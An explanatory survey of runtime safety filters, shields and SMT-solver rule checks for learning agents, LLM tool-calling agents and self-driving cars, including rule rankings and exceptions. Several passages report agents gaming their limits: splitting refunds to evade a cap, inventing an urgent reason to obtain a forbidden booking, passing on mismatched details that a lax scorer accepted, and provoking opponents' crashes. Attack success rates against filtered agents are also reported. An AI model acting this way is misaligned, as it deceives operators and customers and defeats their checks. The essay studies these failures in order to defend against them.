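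The checks that use only code take less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo. On the benchmark's 97 tasks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer than agents without a policy. Tiffany and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who fully controlled the agent could reach their goal without violating the policy. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Most of the remaining attacks concerned content, such as false statements in a document that the agent was allowed to write.

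### When a legal action leads to a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from an obstacle, and can brake at 5 m/s². Every second, its filter checks a new action against one rule, that the car must not touch the obstacle. The planner proposes to keep the same speed for one more second. That would leave 25 metres, so the filter allows it. But the car needs 40 metres to stop from that speed, so it will hit the obstacle whatever the planner proposes next.

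The stopping distance follows from the speed v and the braking rate a. Braking to a halt takes v/a seconds, and the average speed during that time is v/2. The car therefore travels

v/2 × v/a = v²/2a

which for this car is 400/10 = 40 metres. The stronger rule is that the remaining distance d must always satisfy

d ≥ v²/2a

The filter applies this rule to the situation after the proposed action:

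```
(define-fun stopping ((v Real)) Real (/ (* v v) 10.0))

(push)
(assert (>= 25.0 (stopping 20.0)))   ; keep speed for 1 s
(check-sat)                          ; unsat, so block
(pop)

(push)
(assert (>= 27.5 (stopping 15.0)))   ; brake for 1 s
(check-sat)                          ; sat, so permit
(pop)
```

The table compares the two actions and follows the braking car until it stops.

| Situation | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
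|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 45 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| After 1 s at the same speed | 25 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| After 1 s of braking | 27.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| After 2 s of braking | 15 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| After 3 s of braking | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| After 4 s of braking | 5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m |

While the car brakes, the distance left always exceeds the distance it needs to stop by 5 metres, so braking remains a legal action at every step. To keep its speed for a full second before braking, the car would have needed 60 metres at the start, 20 to drive and 40 to stop. The controller in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) likewise lets the car speed up only if there is room to accelerate and then brake to a stop.

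If the obstacle is a car coming the other way, the gap has to cover both cars' stopping distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves a rule of this kind for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for automated cars. The full rule also allows for the worst the cars could do before they start to brake.

### A safe action must remain

The braking rule is a special case of a general condition: an action is safe only if a safe action will remain afterwards. A set of safe states makes this precise without circular reasoning. Every state in the set must obey the rules and have at least one action that leads to a state in the set. The filter allows only those actions.

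*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the largest such set the maximal safe set. For the car, it contains the states in which the distance left is at least v²/2a. If the car is outside this set but has not hit anything yet, it is in what *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls an "inevitable collision state". Shields for reinforcement learning compute a set like this in advance.

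Tool-calling agents can also run into dead ends. Suppose an airline requires its agent to refund the original card after a cancellation, and forbids refunds to a card once the agent has removed it from the account. The agent has cancelled a flight but not yet paid the refund when the customer asks it to remove the card. No rule forbids removing a card, but afterwards the agent cannot pay the refund without breaking a rule. Agent-C would catch this by checking whether any continuation obeys both rules. The solver finds none, so the filter blocks the removal until the agent has paid the refund.

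Suppose the agent may instead send the refund to a new card if the customer supplies one. The solver permits the removal because it finds a continuation in which the customer does so, but the real customer might never reply. If other people or systems affect what happens next, the agent must still have a safe action available whatever they do. MENTOR therefore models the task as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results.

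### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

For many systems, nobody knows a formula like v²/2a. A filter can instead simulate a fixed number of steps ahead and allow an action only if some continuation avoids a violation for that long. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) does this with a simulator of the game. With n possible actions and H steps, there are up to nᴴ continuations, which is more than a million for four actions and ten steps. To save time, the method first simulates the actions the agent would choose and explores alternatives only if those lead to a violation.

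A solver can search the possible sequences of later actions without listing each one. The filter declares separate speed and distance variables for every step, adds the equations that connect them, and uses the solver to find actions that keep every step legal. Searching many steps ahead can still be slow, because each step adds more variables and choices.

Whichever method the filter uses, it cannot detect a violation that happens after the last step it checks. In the braking example, a two-step look-ahead still allows the car to keep its speed, because after one second at 20 m/s and one of braking, the car is 7.5 metres from the obstacle. A three-step look-ahead rejects the plan, because the car would travel another 12.5 metres in the third second even with full braking.

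Checking three steps ahead is not enough at higher speeds. At 40 m/s the car needs 160 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid an obstacle 150 metres away. But after three seconds of braking it would still be 52.5 metres from the obstacle, so the filter would detect no violation. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) notes that a bounded shield can therefore lead an agent from a safe state into an unsafe one. *MANTRA* searches for faulty sequences of tool calls only up to a set length, so it cannot rule out longer ones.

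One remedy is to look further ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that looks only two steps ahead, which keeps it out of a nearby vat of acid but doesn't stop it from stepping onto a conveyor belt that leads to another vat. An earlier method simulates 15 steps in a compact learned model of the environment. The 2023 paper adds a learned estimate of the danger after the last simulated step. Both methods can detect more distant dangers, but errors in the learned parts can still let an unsafe action through.

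If the filter has an accurate model, it can instead require the look-ahead to end in a state known to stay safe. For a car facing a fixed obstacle, that state is standing still. The filter then permits an action only if the car can stop within the look-ahead without hitting anything. If the look-ahead is too short, the filter may refuse safe actions, but it will not approve one that makes a later violation unavoidable. For an agent that handles bookings, a suitable end state might be one in which it has paid every refund it owes.

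## Connecting the filter to the system that chooses

A filter can remove a forbidden action before the agent chooses, replace it with a permitted one afterwards, refuse it and give the reason, or prevent a language model from writing it. The same rules can produce quite different behaviour depending on which method the designer picks.

### Removing and replacing actions

Suppose an agent picks a refund at random: nothing with 10% probability, 80 euros with 30% and 200 euros with 60%. The cap forbids the 200 euros. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of handling this. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose, then swaps a forbidden action for a fixed fallback or a random permitted action. Projection swaps a forbidden action for the nearest permitted one.

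| What the filter does with the 200-euro refund | Agent pays 0 | Agent pays 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25% | 75% |
| Replacement with a random permitted refund | 40% | 60% |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback of 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Projection to the nearest permitted refund | 10% | 90% |

Masking preserves the agent's preferences among the permitted refunds, so a refund of 80 euros remains three times as likely as no refund. But the filter has to check every action before each choice, and the agent has to accept a list of options. That is easy with three refunds and hard with a steering angle or a free-text argument. Replacement only needs a check of the proposed action and one fallback known to be safe, so it is the practical option when there is no time to work out every permitted action. Projection needs a way to measure the distance between actions. This is straightforward for amounts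 of money, but there is no obvious distance between cancelling a flight and sending an email.

Projection can also hide information from an agent that is still learning. If the agent may pay any amount up to 100 euros, proposals of 110 and 900 both become 100 and get the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 110 was closer to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". One remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action.

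Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the agents safe. Replacement is the simplest method but performed best on average, and adding a penalty each time the filter intervened improved training further. However, results from two small control tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking.

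### How a shield is computed

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields, which enforce rules on running systems, to learning agents. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

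The method first turns these rules into an automaton that tracks how long the valve has been open or closed. The method also needs a rough model of the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The method doesn't need the exact flow or the energy costs, which the agent learns by itself.

Combining the automaton and the model gives a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks a water level that the model allows, and the agent picks a valve setting. An algorithm then finds the maximal safe set. It can do this by starting with all states that break no rule and repeatedly deleting those from which the environment could force the agent out of the remaining set. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in the maximal safe set.

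For the tank, this produces two limits that nobody wrote down. The agent may not open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would bring 94 litres to 100. It may not close the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. The shield's guarantee depends on the model. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank.

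All of this happens before training. For the tank, it took less than a second. At run time the shield only looks up the current state, so it needs no solver.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, as in masking. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, so that the shield interferes less.

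In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy considerably sooner. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

### Risk thresholds

A shield that forbids every action with any chance of harm can leave an agent with nothing to do in a random environment. Newer shields therefore often work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that computes such shields and connects them to standard training software. It defines the risk of taking action a in state s as

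risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent could achieve from there. If a step leads to a completely safe tile with a probability of 90% and otherwise to a tile where r is 0.05, its risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits the step, and one with a threshold of 0.001 blocks it. If every action exceeds the threshold, the preemptive shield offers the least risky ones.

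Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. With a shield at either threshold, agents earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell in. Agents without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal. The shield for this grid was based on the opponent's worst-case behavior and allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

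The threshold limits the risk of each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. But an agent chasing reward may take another risk at the next step, and small risks add up over a long task. Limiting the risk of a whole task therefore requires a lower threshold or a running total of the risk already taken. The calculation doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, which is an ethical question.

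TempestPy supports both preemptive and post-posed filtering. Preemptive filtering requires a learning algorithm that accepts an action mask, while post-posed filtering works with any algorithm but can bias what the agent learns. The library has to list every state of its model individually, so it handles only small environments.

### What shielded agents fail to learn

An agent that a filter keeps out of lava never receives the penalty for falling in. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studies the consequences in a two-player version of *Snake*. The shield computes risks during play, while the snake is travelling along a corridor to the next crossing. Computing risks up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, whereas computing a shield in advance for a comparable setting had taken about six hours for 10 steps.

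The shield helped during training. However, a blocked action produces no bad outcome, so the agent may continue to rate it highly and choose it as soon as the shield is gone. To counter this, the researchers also tried "informed" shields, which subtract 100 points for each blocked action. They then had agents from each kind of training play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
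|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that only blocks | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk threshold | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with a shield in place. Without one, the agent that had learned from its own crashes did best, and the one whose shield had only blocked actions did worst. Penalties helped, but not enough to match the agent that had learned from crashes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash later, which makes the connection between the move and the crash harder to learn.

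So the shield has to stay in place after training. A long record without violations doesn't show that the agent is safe without the shield, because the two produced that record together. Alshiekh and colleagues had already concluded that post-posed shields are still needed after training, whether or not the agent is punished for the actions that the shield replaces.

*Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) relies more on the agent's own learning. The designer lists unsafe actions and actions that can't be part of the best solution, which speeds up training because the agent has less to explore. The list need not be complete, since any unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest reward and the agent learns to avoid similar ones. But the agent has to take an unlisted unsafe action to learn from it, which is acceptable in a simulator and much less so with customers'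 money. A mistaken entry can also rule out the best action.

### Refusals that give a reason

A deployed language model usually doesn't update its weights after each action, so it learns from a refusal only through what the filter writes into the conversation. After a bare refusal, the model often makes the same call again. *LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, comparing a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

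| Result over all five models | No filter | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out legally | – | 34 | 48 |

When refusals included reasons, the agents repeated fewer calls and recovered more of the refused actions, but still only 9.1% of them. Presumably, no change could have made some of the others legal. The difference in task success between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance. Compared with no filter, refusals with reasons raised the success rate of the 2-billion-parameter model by 4.4 percentage points and lowered that of the 27-billion-parameter model by 6.5.

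The feedback can be more specific than a rule. *PolicyGuard* reads the conversation and identifies the missing step or the next question to ask. A designer also has to decide when to stop retrying. The filter in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a set number of retries, then permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives all the history and feedback.

### MENTOR: a refusal with a permitted alternative

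The travel filter MENTOR also proposes a call that the agent is allowed to make. If the agent skipped a step, MENTOR proposes that step. If an argument is wrong, Z3 looks for a permitted value.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago. The company allows business class only for an urgent reason and if economy is full, and the user has given no reason. As in the earlier search for a permitted refund, the arguments of the call become variables, while the facts from the history stay fixed. A simplified version looks like this:

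```
(declare-const cabin String)
(define-fun business_ok () Bool false)   ; from the history
(assert (or (= cabin "economy") (= cabin "business")))
(assert (=> (= cabin "business") business_ok))
(check-sat)                              ; sat
(get-value (cabin))                      ; "economy"
```

MENTOR also keeps the origin and destination fixed, because otherwise the solver could "repair" the booking by sending the traveller somewhere else. Similarly, without the line that lists the two cabins, any text other than "business" would satisfy the rule.

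*LEANGUARD* can also compute repairs, though so far only on recorded runs. Its search found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of 252 refusals caused by an argument's value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method.

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks from four domains of the MANTRA benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The table shows the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded:

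| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Part of the gain is in consistency. On the airline tasks, Haiku succeeded in an average of 67% of single attempts both with and without MENTOR, but it succeeded five times in a row more often with MENTOR.

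The guidance seems to matter a good deal. On one business-class task, the rule-based filter AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight. In another task, the language-model judge DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misclassified each one as needing the customer's confirmation. But with the open-weight model Qwen3.6 on the operations tasks, AgentSpec did better than MENTOR in single attempts, reaching 84% compared with 79%.

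The results also depend on which model translates the manuals into rules. Claude Opus 5 did this for the main tests. When a Claude Sonnet model did it instead, the share of operations tasks that the small model Qwen3 completed in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%. Because MENTOR checks only tool calls, Anand and colleagues do not consider it suitable for agents that talk with customers. The retail and airline tasks are adapted from τ²-bench, so results on them aren't comparable with the earlier results on that benchmark.

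### Blocking words as the model writes

Some models ignore the filter's advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check a food inventory before giving a patient milk. MENTOR blocked the action and named the missing check, but the model tried other calls, proposed giving the milk again, and never treated the patient.

For such models, MENTOR has a second version that acts on tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. It gives zero probability to any token that can lead only to forbidden tool names. While `book_flight` and `book_train` are both forbidden, the filter can block their shared beginning, but once flights are permitted it must allow that beginning. It also adds 0.5 or more to the probability of tokens that continue a recommended call, then rescales all the probabilities. Adding 0.5 raises a token from 5% to about 37% if the filter changes nothing else. With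 this version, Llama checked the inventory in the milk task, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

Llama completed 9% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all five attempts with written advice and 42% with token blocking. Qwen3.6, which follows advice better, did worse with token blocking on the retail tasks, completing 18% instead of 39% and proposing about 15 calls per task instead of 10. Token blocking needs access to the model's probabilities and separate code for each model's call format. Because it checks arguments one by one, it can let a forbidden combination through, so MENTOR also has to check the finished call.

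### What the chooser does with a gap

In all of these designs, the chooser can exploit whatever the rules leave out. The cap of 100 euros per refund blocks a refund of 200 euros but allows two refunds of 100. An agent that can plan two calls can choose this plan, which scores 9, over the legitimate refund of 80 euros, which scores 6.

If 1,000 plans pass the filter and one of them exploits a gap in the rules, an agent that picks at random will choose that plan once in 1,000 tasks on average. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose it whenever it scores best, even if the agent has no intention to cheat. Such a plan often does score best, because rules tend to forbid actions that would otherwise score well. A better planner considers more plans, so it is more likely to find one that exploits a gap.

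The missing rule concerns the total:

```
(declare-const paid Int)      ; refunds already paid
(declare-const refund Int)
(assert (>= refund 0))
(assert (<= (+ paid refund) 100))

(push)
(assert (= paid 100))
(assert (= refund 100))
(check-sat)                   ; unsat, so block
(pop)
```

The filter now has to keep an accurate total. If the agent sends both refunds at once, both checks may run while `paid` is still zero. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by recording a call before the tool runs and reserving that call's share of the budget while the outcome is unknown. The designer must also decide what counts towards the total. If `paid` covers one order, an agent can split the money over two orders, and if it covers only refunds, the agent can add a voucher.

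Agents find such gaps. An explanation that helps an agent recover from a refusal can also show it what to fake. In the business-class task, the booking tool's error message mentioned that an urgent reason was required, and agents without a filter often invented one. Progent, a filter whose rules checked only that the arguments had valid types, let the invented reasons through. DynaGuard blocked them in 10 runs and accepted them in 2. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's original request, so the agent can't supply its own, and its refusal message suggests economy class without indicating what would get a business-class booking approved.

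A similar gap appeared in the scoring of SOP-Bench, a benchmark with patient-registration tasks. Agents had to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass them on, but the scorer didn't check those details. Anand and colleagues found that, without a filter, 68% of Qwen3's "successful" runs passed on details that didn't match the lookups. MENTOR has a rule that compares the details with the lookups, and none of the successful runs with its written advice had a mismatch.

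In *Snake*, the shield prevented the agent's snake from crashing into its opponent. Agents trained with a shield and a reward for risky play learned to win by making the opponent crash into them, which the game allows and the reward encouraged. A car with the same rule and a similar incentive could cause accidents without driving into anyone.

*LEANGUARD* checks tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from writing something harmful to a customer. Even a complete rule on refunds would not stop the agent from promising a customer 200 euros in writing. On a benchmark of attacks, those that worked through the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the filter and 41.0% without it.

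## Preferences, exceptions and conflicting rules

Some rules should usually hold but may sometimes give way. A travel company may want its agent to keep a customer's itinerary private, but also to arrange an early check-in, which requires sending the itinerary to the hotel. If both rules are hard constraints, no action satisfies both. The designer has to decide which one gives way, using weights, a ranking or a written exception.

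### Weighted rules

In MaxSMT, the solver must meet every hard rule and break soft rules with the smallest possible total weight. If bᵢ is 1 when soft rule i is broken and 0 otherwise, the solver minimises

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein (2015), in *νZ*, describe the extension of Z3 that solves such problems. Its command `assert-soft` adds a soft rule with a weight. Suppose privacy weighs 10, and three services that need the itinerary weigh 4 each:

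```
(declare-const share Bool)       ; send the itinerary
(declare-const checkin Bool)     ; early check-in
(declare-const pickup Bool)      ; pickup from the station
(declare-const dinner Bool)      ; late dinner
(assert (=> (or checkin pickup dinner) share))

(assert-soft (not share) :weight 10)
(assert-soft checkin :weight 4)
(assert-soft pickup :weight 4)
(assert-soft dinner :weight 4)
(check-sat)
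(get-model)                      ; share = true
```

Keeping the itinerary private would mean giving up all three services, for a total penalty of 12. Sharing it carries a penalty of only 10, so the solver breaks the privacy rule. With two services, the penalty for keeping it private would be 8, and the solver would follow the rule. The result therefore depends on how many conveniences someone happened to list. An author who splits "early check-in" into "check in before noon" and "room ready on arrival", at 4 points each, unintentionally doubles its weight.

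One of νZ's methods, MaxRes, uses unsatisfiable cores to find the solution that loses the fewest points. Privacy and early check-in contradict each other, so any solution loses at least 4 points. The solver records this loss, subtracts 4 from both weights and adds a weaker soft rule that at least one of the two should hold. Privacy has 6 points left. The conflict with the pickup removes another 4, and the conflict with dinner removes the last 2. The recorded loss is now 10, and sharing the itinerary satisfies all the remaining rules, so 10 is the lowest possible loss.

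### Strict rankings

Under a strict ranking, the solver breaks the top rule as little as possible and uses the next rule only to choose between solutions that tie on the first. This order is called lexicographic, because dictionaries compare words letter by letter in the same way. νZ uses it by default when a script has several objectives, so it is enough to put privacy in a group of its own:

```
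(assert-soft (not share) :id privacy)
(assert-soft checkin :weight 4 :id convenience)
(assert-soft pickup :weight 4 :id convenience)
(assert-soft dinner :weight 4 :id convenience)
```

The itinerary now stays private however many services the second group contains.

For yes-or-no rules, a large enough weight has the same effect as a ranking, as with the penalty for forbidden refunds. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that any weight greater than the total weight of all the other soft rules is enough. A privacy weight of 13 would do here, but adding a fourth service would raise the total to 16, and the weight would have to be increased, while a ranking would not need this adjustment.

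Strict rankings work poorly when rules can be broken by degrees. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares two driving plans. The first violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100, and the second violates them by 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking picks the first plan because it violates the higher rule by 0.001 less, even though it violates the lower rule by 98 more.

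Their remedy is to sort violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can then count as equally bad, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as worse. In their main example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. The bands run from 0 to 1 for collisions, 0 to 6 for progress and 0 to 3 for the lane. Because the bands are small whole numbers, the planner can give each rule its own binary digits and pack the whole ranking into one cost:

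cost = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Somebody still has to choose the edges of the bands, and two nearly identical violations count as different if they fall on opposite sides of an edge. Because these plans break rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each one, with a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve.

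### Rulebooks

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presents an earlier planner that looks for the least serious violation when a vehicle cannot reach its goal without breaking a safety rule. The researchers ran it on a self-driving golf cart, which left its lane to overtake a stalled vehicle and then came back.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the approach used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule is a function that gives 0 for full compliance and a larger number for a worse violation. If the speed limit is 45 km/h, a rule that gives 1 for any speeding is of little use once the car has to speed, because 46 and 90 km/h get the same score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring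 how long the car is above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess.

One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. Suppose a car meets an obstacle. Getting past it ranks highest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle both rank below that, with neither ranked above the other. The car can squeeze past within its lane or swing wide across the line. Both are better than stopping, but the rulebook doesn't rank one above the other. In the researchers' experiment, the car crossed the line when clearance ranked above lane keeping and stayed in its lane when the order was reversed.

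Leaving some pairs of rules unranked lets one authority write a general rulebook and others complete it. The paper proves that ranking an unranked pair, or adding a new rule at the very bottom, never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Adding a new rule at the top can reverse many of them. νZ's Pareto mode is a related option for unranked objectives. It lists every solution in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and something else has to choose among them. For example, if two non-negative whole numbers must add up to 10 and both should be as large as possible, it returns all 11 ways of splitting the 10.

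Later work has made rulebooks easier to manage. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders. It sorts them into seven groups so that people only have to rank the groups. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a rulebook with a planner that plans further ahead. For example, a car overtaking a long truck may be unable to get back into its lane before a no-overtaking sign. If the planner reacts as soon as the sensors detect the sign, the car can move over in time without breaking any rule.

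### Exceptions

A ranking applies to every conflict between two rules, including conflicts nobody thought of. An exception applies only to the cases its author names. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h, and ambulances on an emergency call may drive at up to 80. The obvious encoding adds a line for the ambulance:

```
(assert (<= speed 50))
(assert (=> emergency (<= speed 80)))
```

An ambulance on a call at 70 km/h still violates the first line. In classical logic, a new condition never brings a solution back, so the author has to write the exception into the original rule, as with Ryanair's refund policy:

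```
(assert (=> (not emergency) (<= speed 50)))
(assert (=> emergency (<= speed 80)))
```

Each further exemption, such as one for police cars, requires editing the first line again, while a stricter limit near schools would need only a new line.

Defeasible logic avoids the rewriting by letting a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. The same policy becomes two rules and a statement of which is stronger:

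```
r1:             =>  limit is 50
r2: emergency   =>  limit is 80
r2 > r1
```

To exempt police cars, the rule writer adds a third rule and states that it is stronger than r1, without changing r1. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes work that encodes traffic rules this way. Besides defeasible rules, the logic has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but not establish one. For example, a report of a faulty siren switch might block the conclusion that an ambulance is on a call without establishing that it is not on one. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) mentions an encoding of Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic of this family.

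When two rules conflict and neither is stronger, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion. If the line `r2 > r1` is missing, an ambulance on a call has no speed limit. A filter that blocks only actions it can prove are forbidden would let the ambulance drive at any speed.

Z3 has no built-in notion of a stronger rule, so other software has to translate defeasible rules into ordinary formulas, adding "unless a stronger rule applies" to each weaker one, and repeat the translation whenever the rules change. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a commercial system from their company, Aethis, that compiles chains such as "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B" into implications for an SMT solver. They argue that language models misjudge such chains. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft-certification cases right and failed all 70 repeated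 attempts at the other seven. By April, under the same model name, it got most of those seven right. The weakness may therefore be disappearing, but a company that relies on the model cannot control when its answers change.

Weights can also stand in for exceptions. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes an agent that chooses the decision with the smallest weighted total of violations, and shows when this reduces to MaxSAT, the version of MaxSMT with only true-or-false variables. If reaching the patient weighs 5 and the speed limit weighs 1, the ambulance speeds. This still counts as a violation, though a justified one, whereas under an exception the ambulance would have broken no rule. The difference matters if someone later reviews the log. Weights also add up, so if reaching the patient meant breaking six minor rules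 of weight 1, the agent would choose not to reach the patient.

For an ambulance on duty, Chang and colleagues suggest ranking progress above the rules on where to drive, so that it may drive against the traffic. Applied strictly, this ranking would let the ambulance drive against the traffic even to gain a second. A written exception can be narrower. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a ban on crossing a solid line, with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. But somebody has to foresee each case, and Halder and colleagues consider it often intractable to list every combination of conflicting rules.

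### Who decides, and how much it matters

Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They put human safety at the top and consider the order of all the other groups open to discussion. They think the rankings that concern safety and liability should come from regulation after a public debate, not from engineers.

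In one of their experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. Its braking is limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 metres to stop and can't avoid a crash. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that are its fault takes priority over avoiding other collisions, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. With only these two rules, any crash that is the car's fault counts as worse than any crash that isn't, regardless of severity.

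In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weights matter. Their controller, which uses a numerical optimiser rather than an SMT solver, penalises violations in four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. They ran it in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenes and compared how well it and the recorded human drivers complied with 16 safety and traffic rules.

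| Penalties for the four tiers | Difference from the human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10⁸, 10⁵, 10² and 1 | −0.04 percentage points |
| 10⁴ for every tier | −0.91 percentage points |
| 10⁸ for every tier | −1.03 percentage points |

Raising all the penalties together didn't help, so the gain seems to come from their order. In another test on 40 scenes, the researchers kept the average penalty constant and increased the ratio between neighbouring tiers from 1 to 1,000, which reduced the shortfall from 1.08 to 0.68 points. These effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first row of the table (−1.07 to +0.52) includes the other two results.

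Hajieghrary and colleagues point out that even the widely spaced penalties do not create a strict ranking. The penalty grows with the square of the violation, so a safety violation of 0.0001 receives a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.0001² = 1, the same as an efficiency violation of 1.

Chang and colleagues also compared their default ranking with human judgement, using a public dataset in which people chose between pairs of driving manoeuvres in 92 scenarios. The ranking agreed with the majority's choice in 80.9% of pairs. That is close to what one can expect from any ranking, since the typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. Choosing the best order of the lower groups separately for each scenario raised agreement to 86.0%, but this was apparently measured on the same pairs used to choose the order. In one scenario where pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default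 ranking favoured swerving to restore the distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course.

Changing the wording of a single rule had an effect of similar size. When the rule about the correct side of the road applied only to the car's centre instead of its whole outline, the preferred manoeuvre changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two points. Such choices look like technical details, and people who debated only the rankings would miss them.

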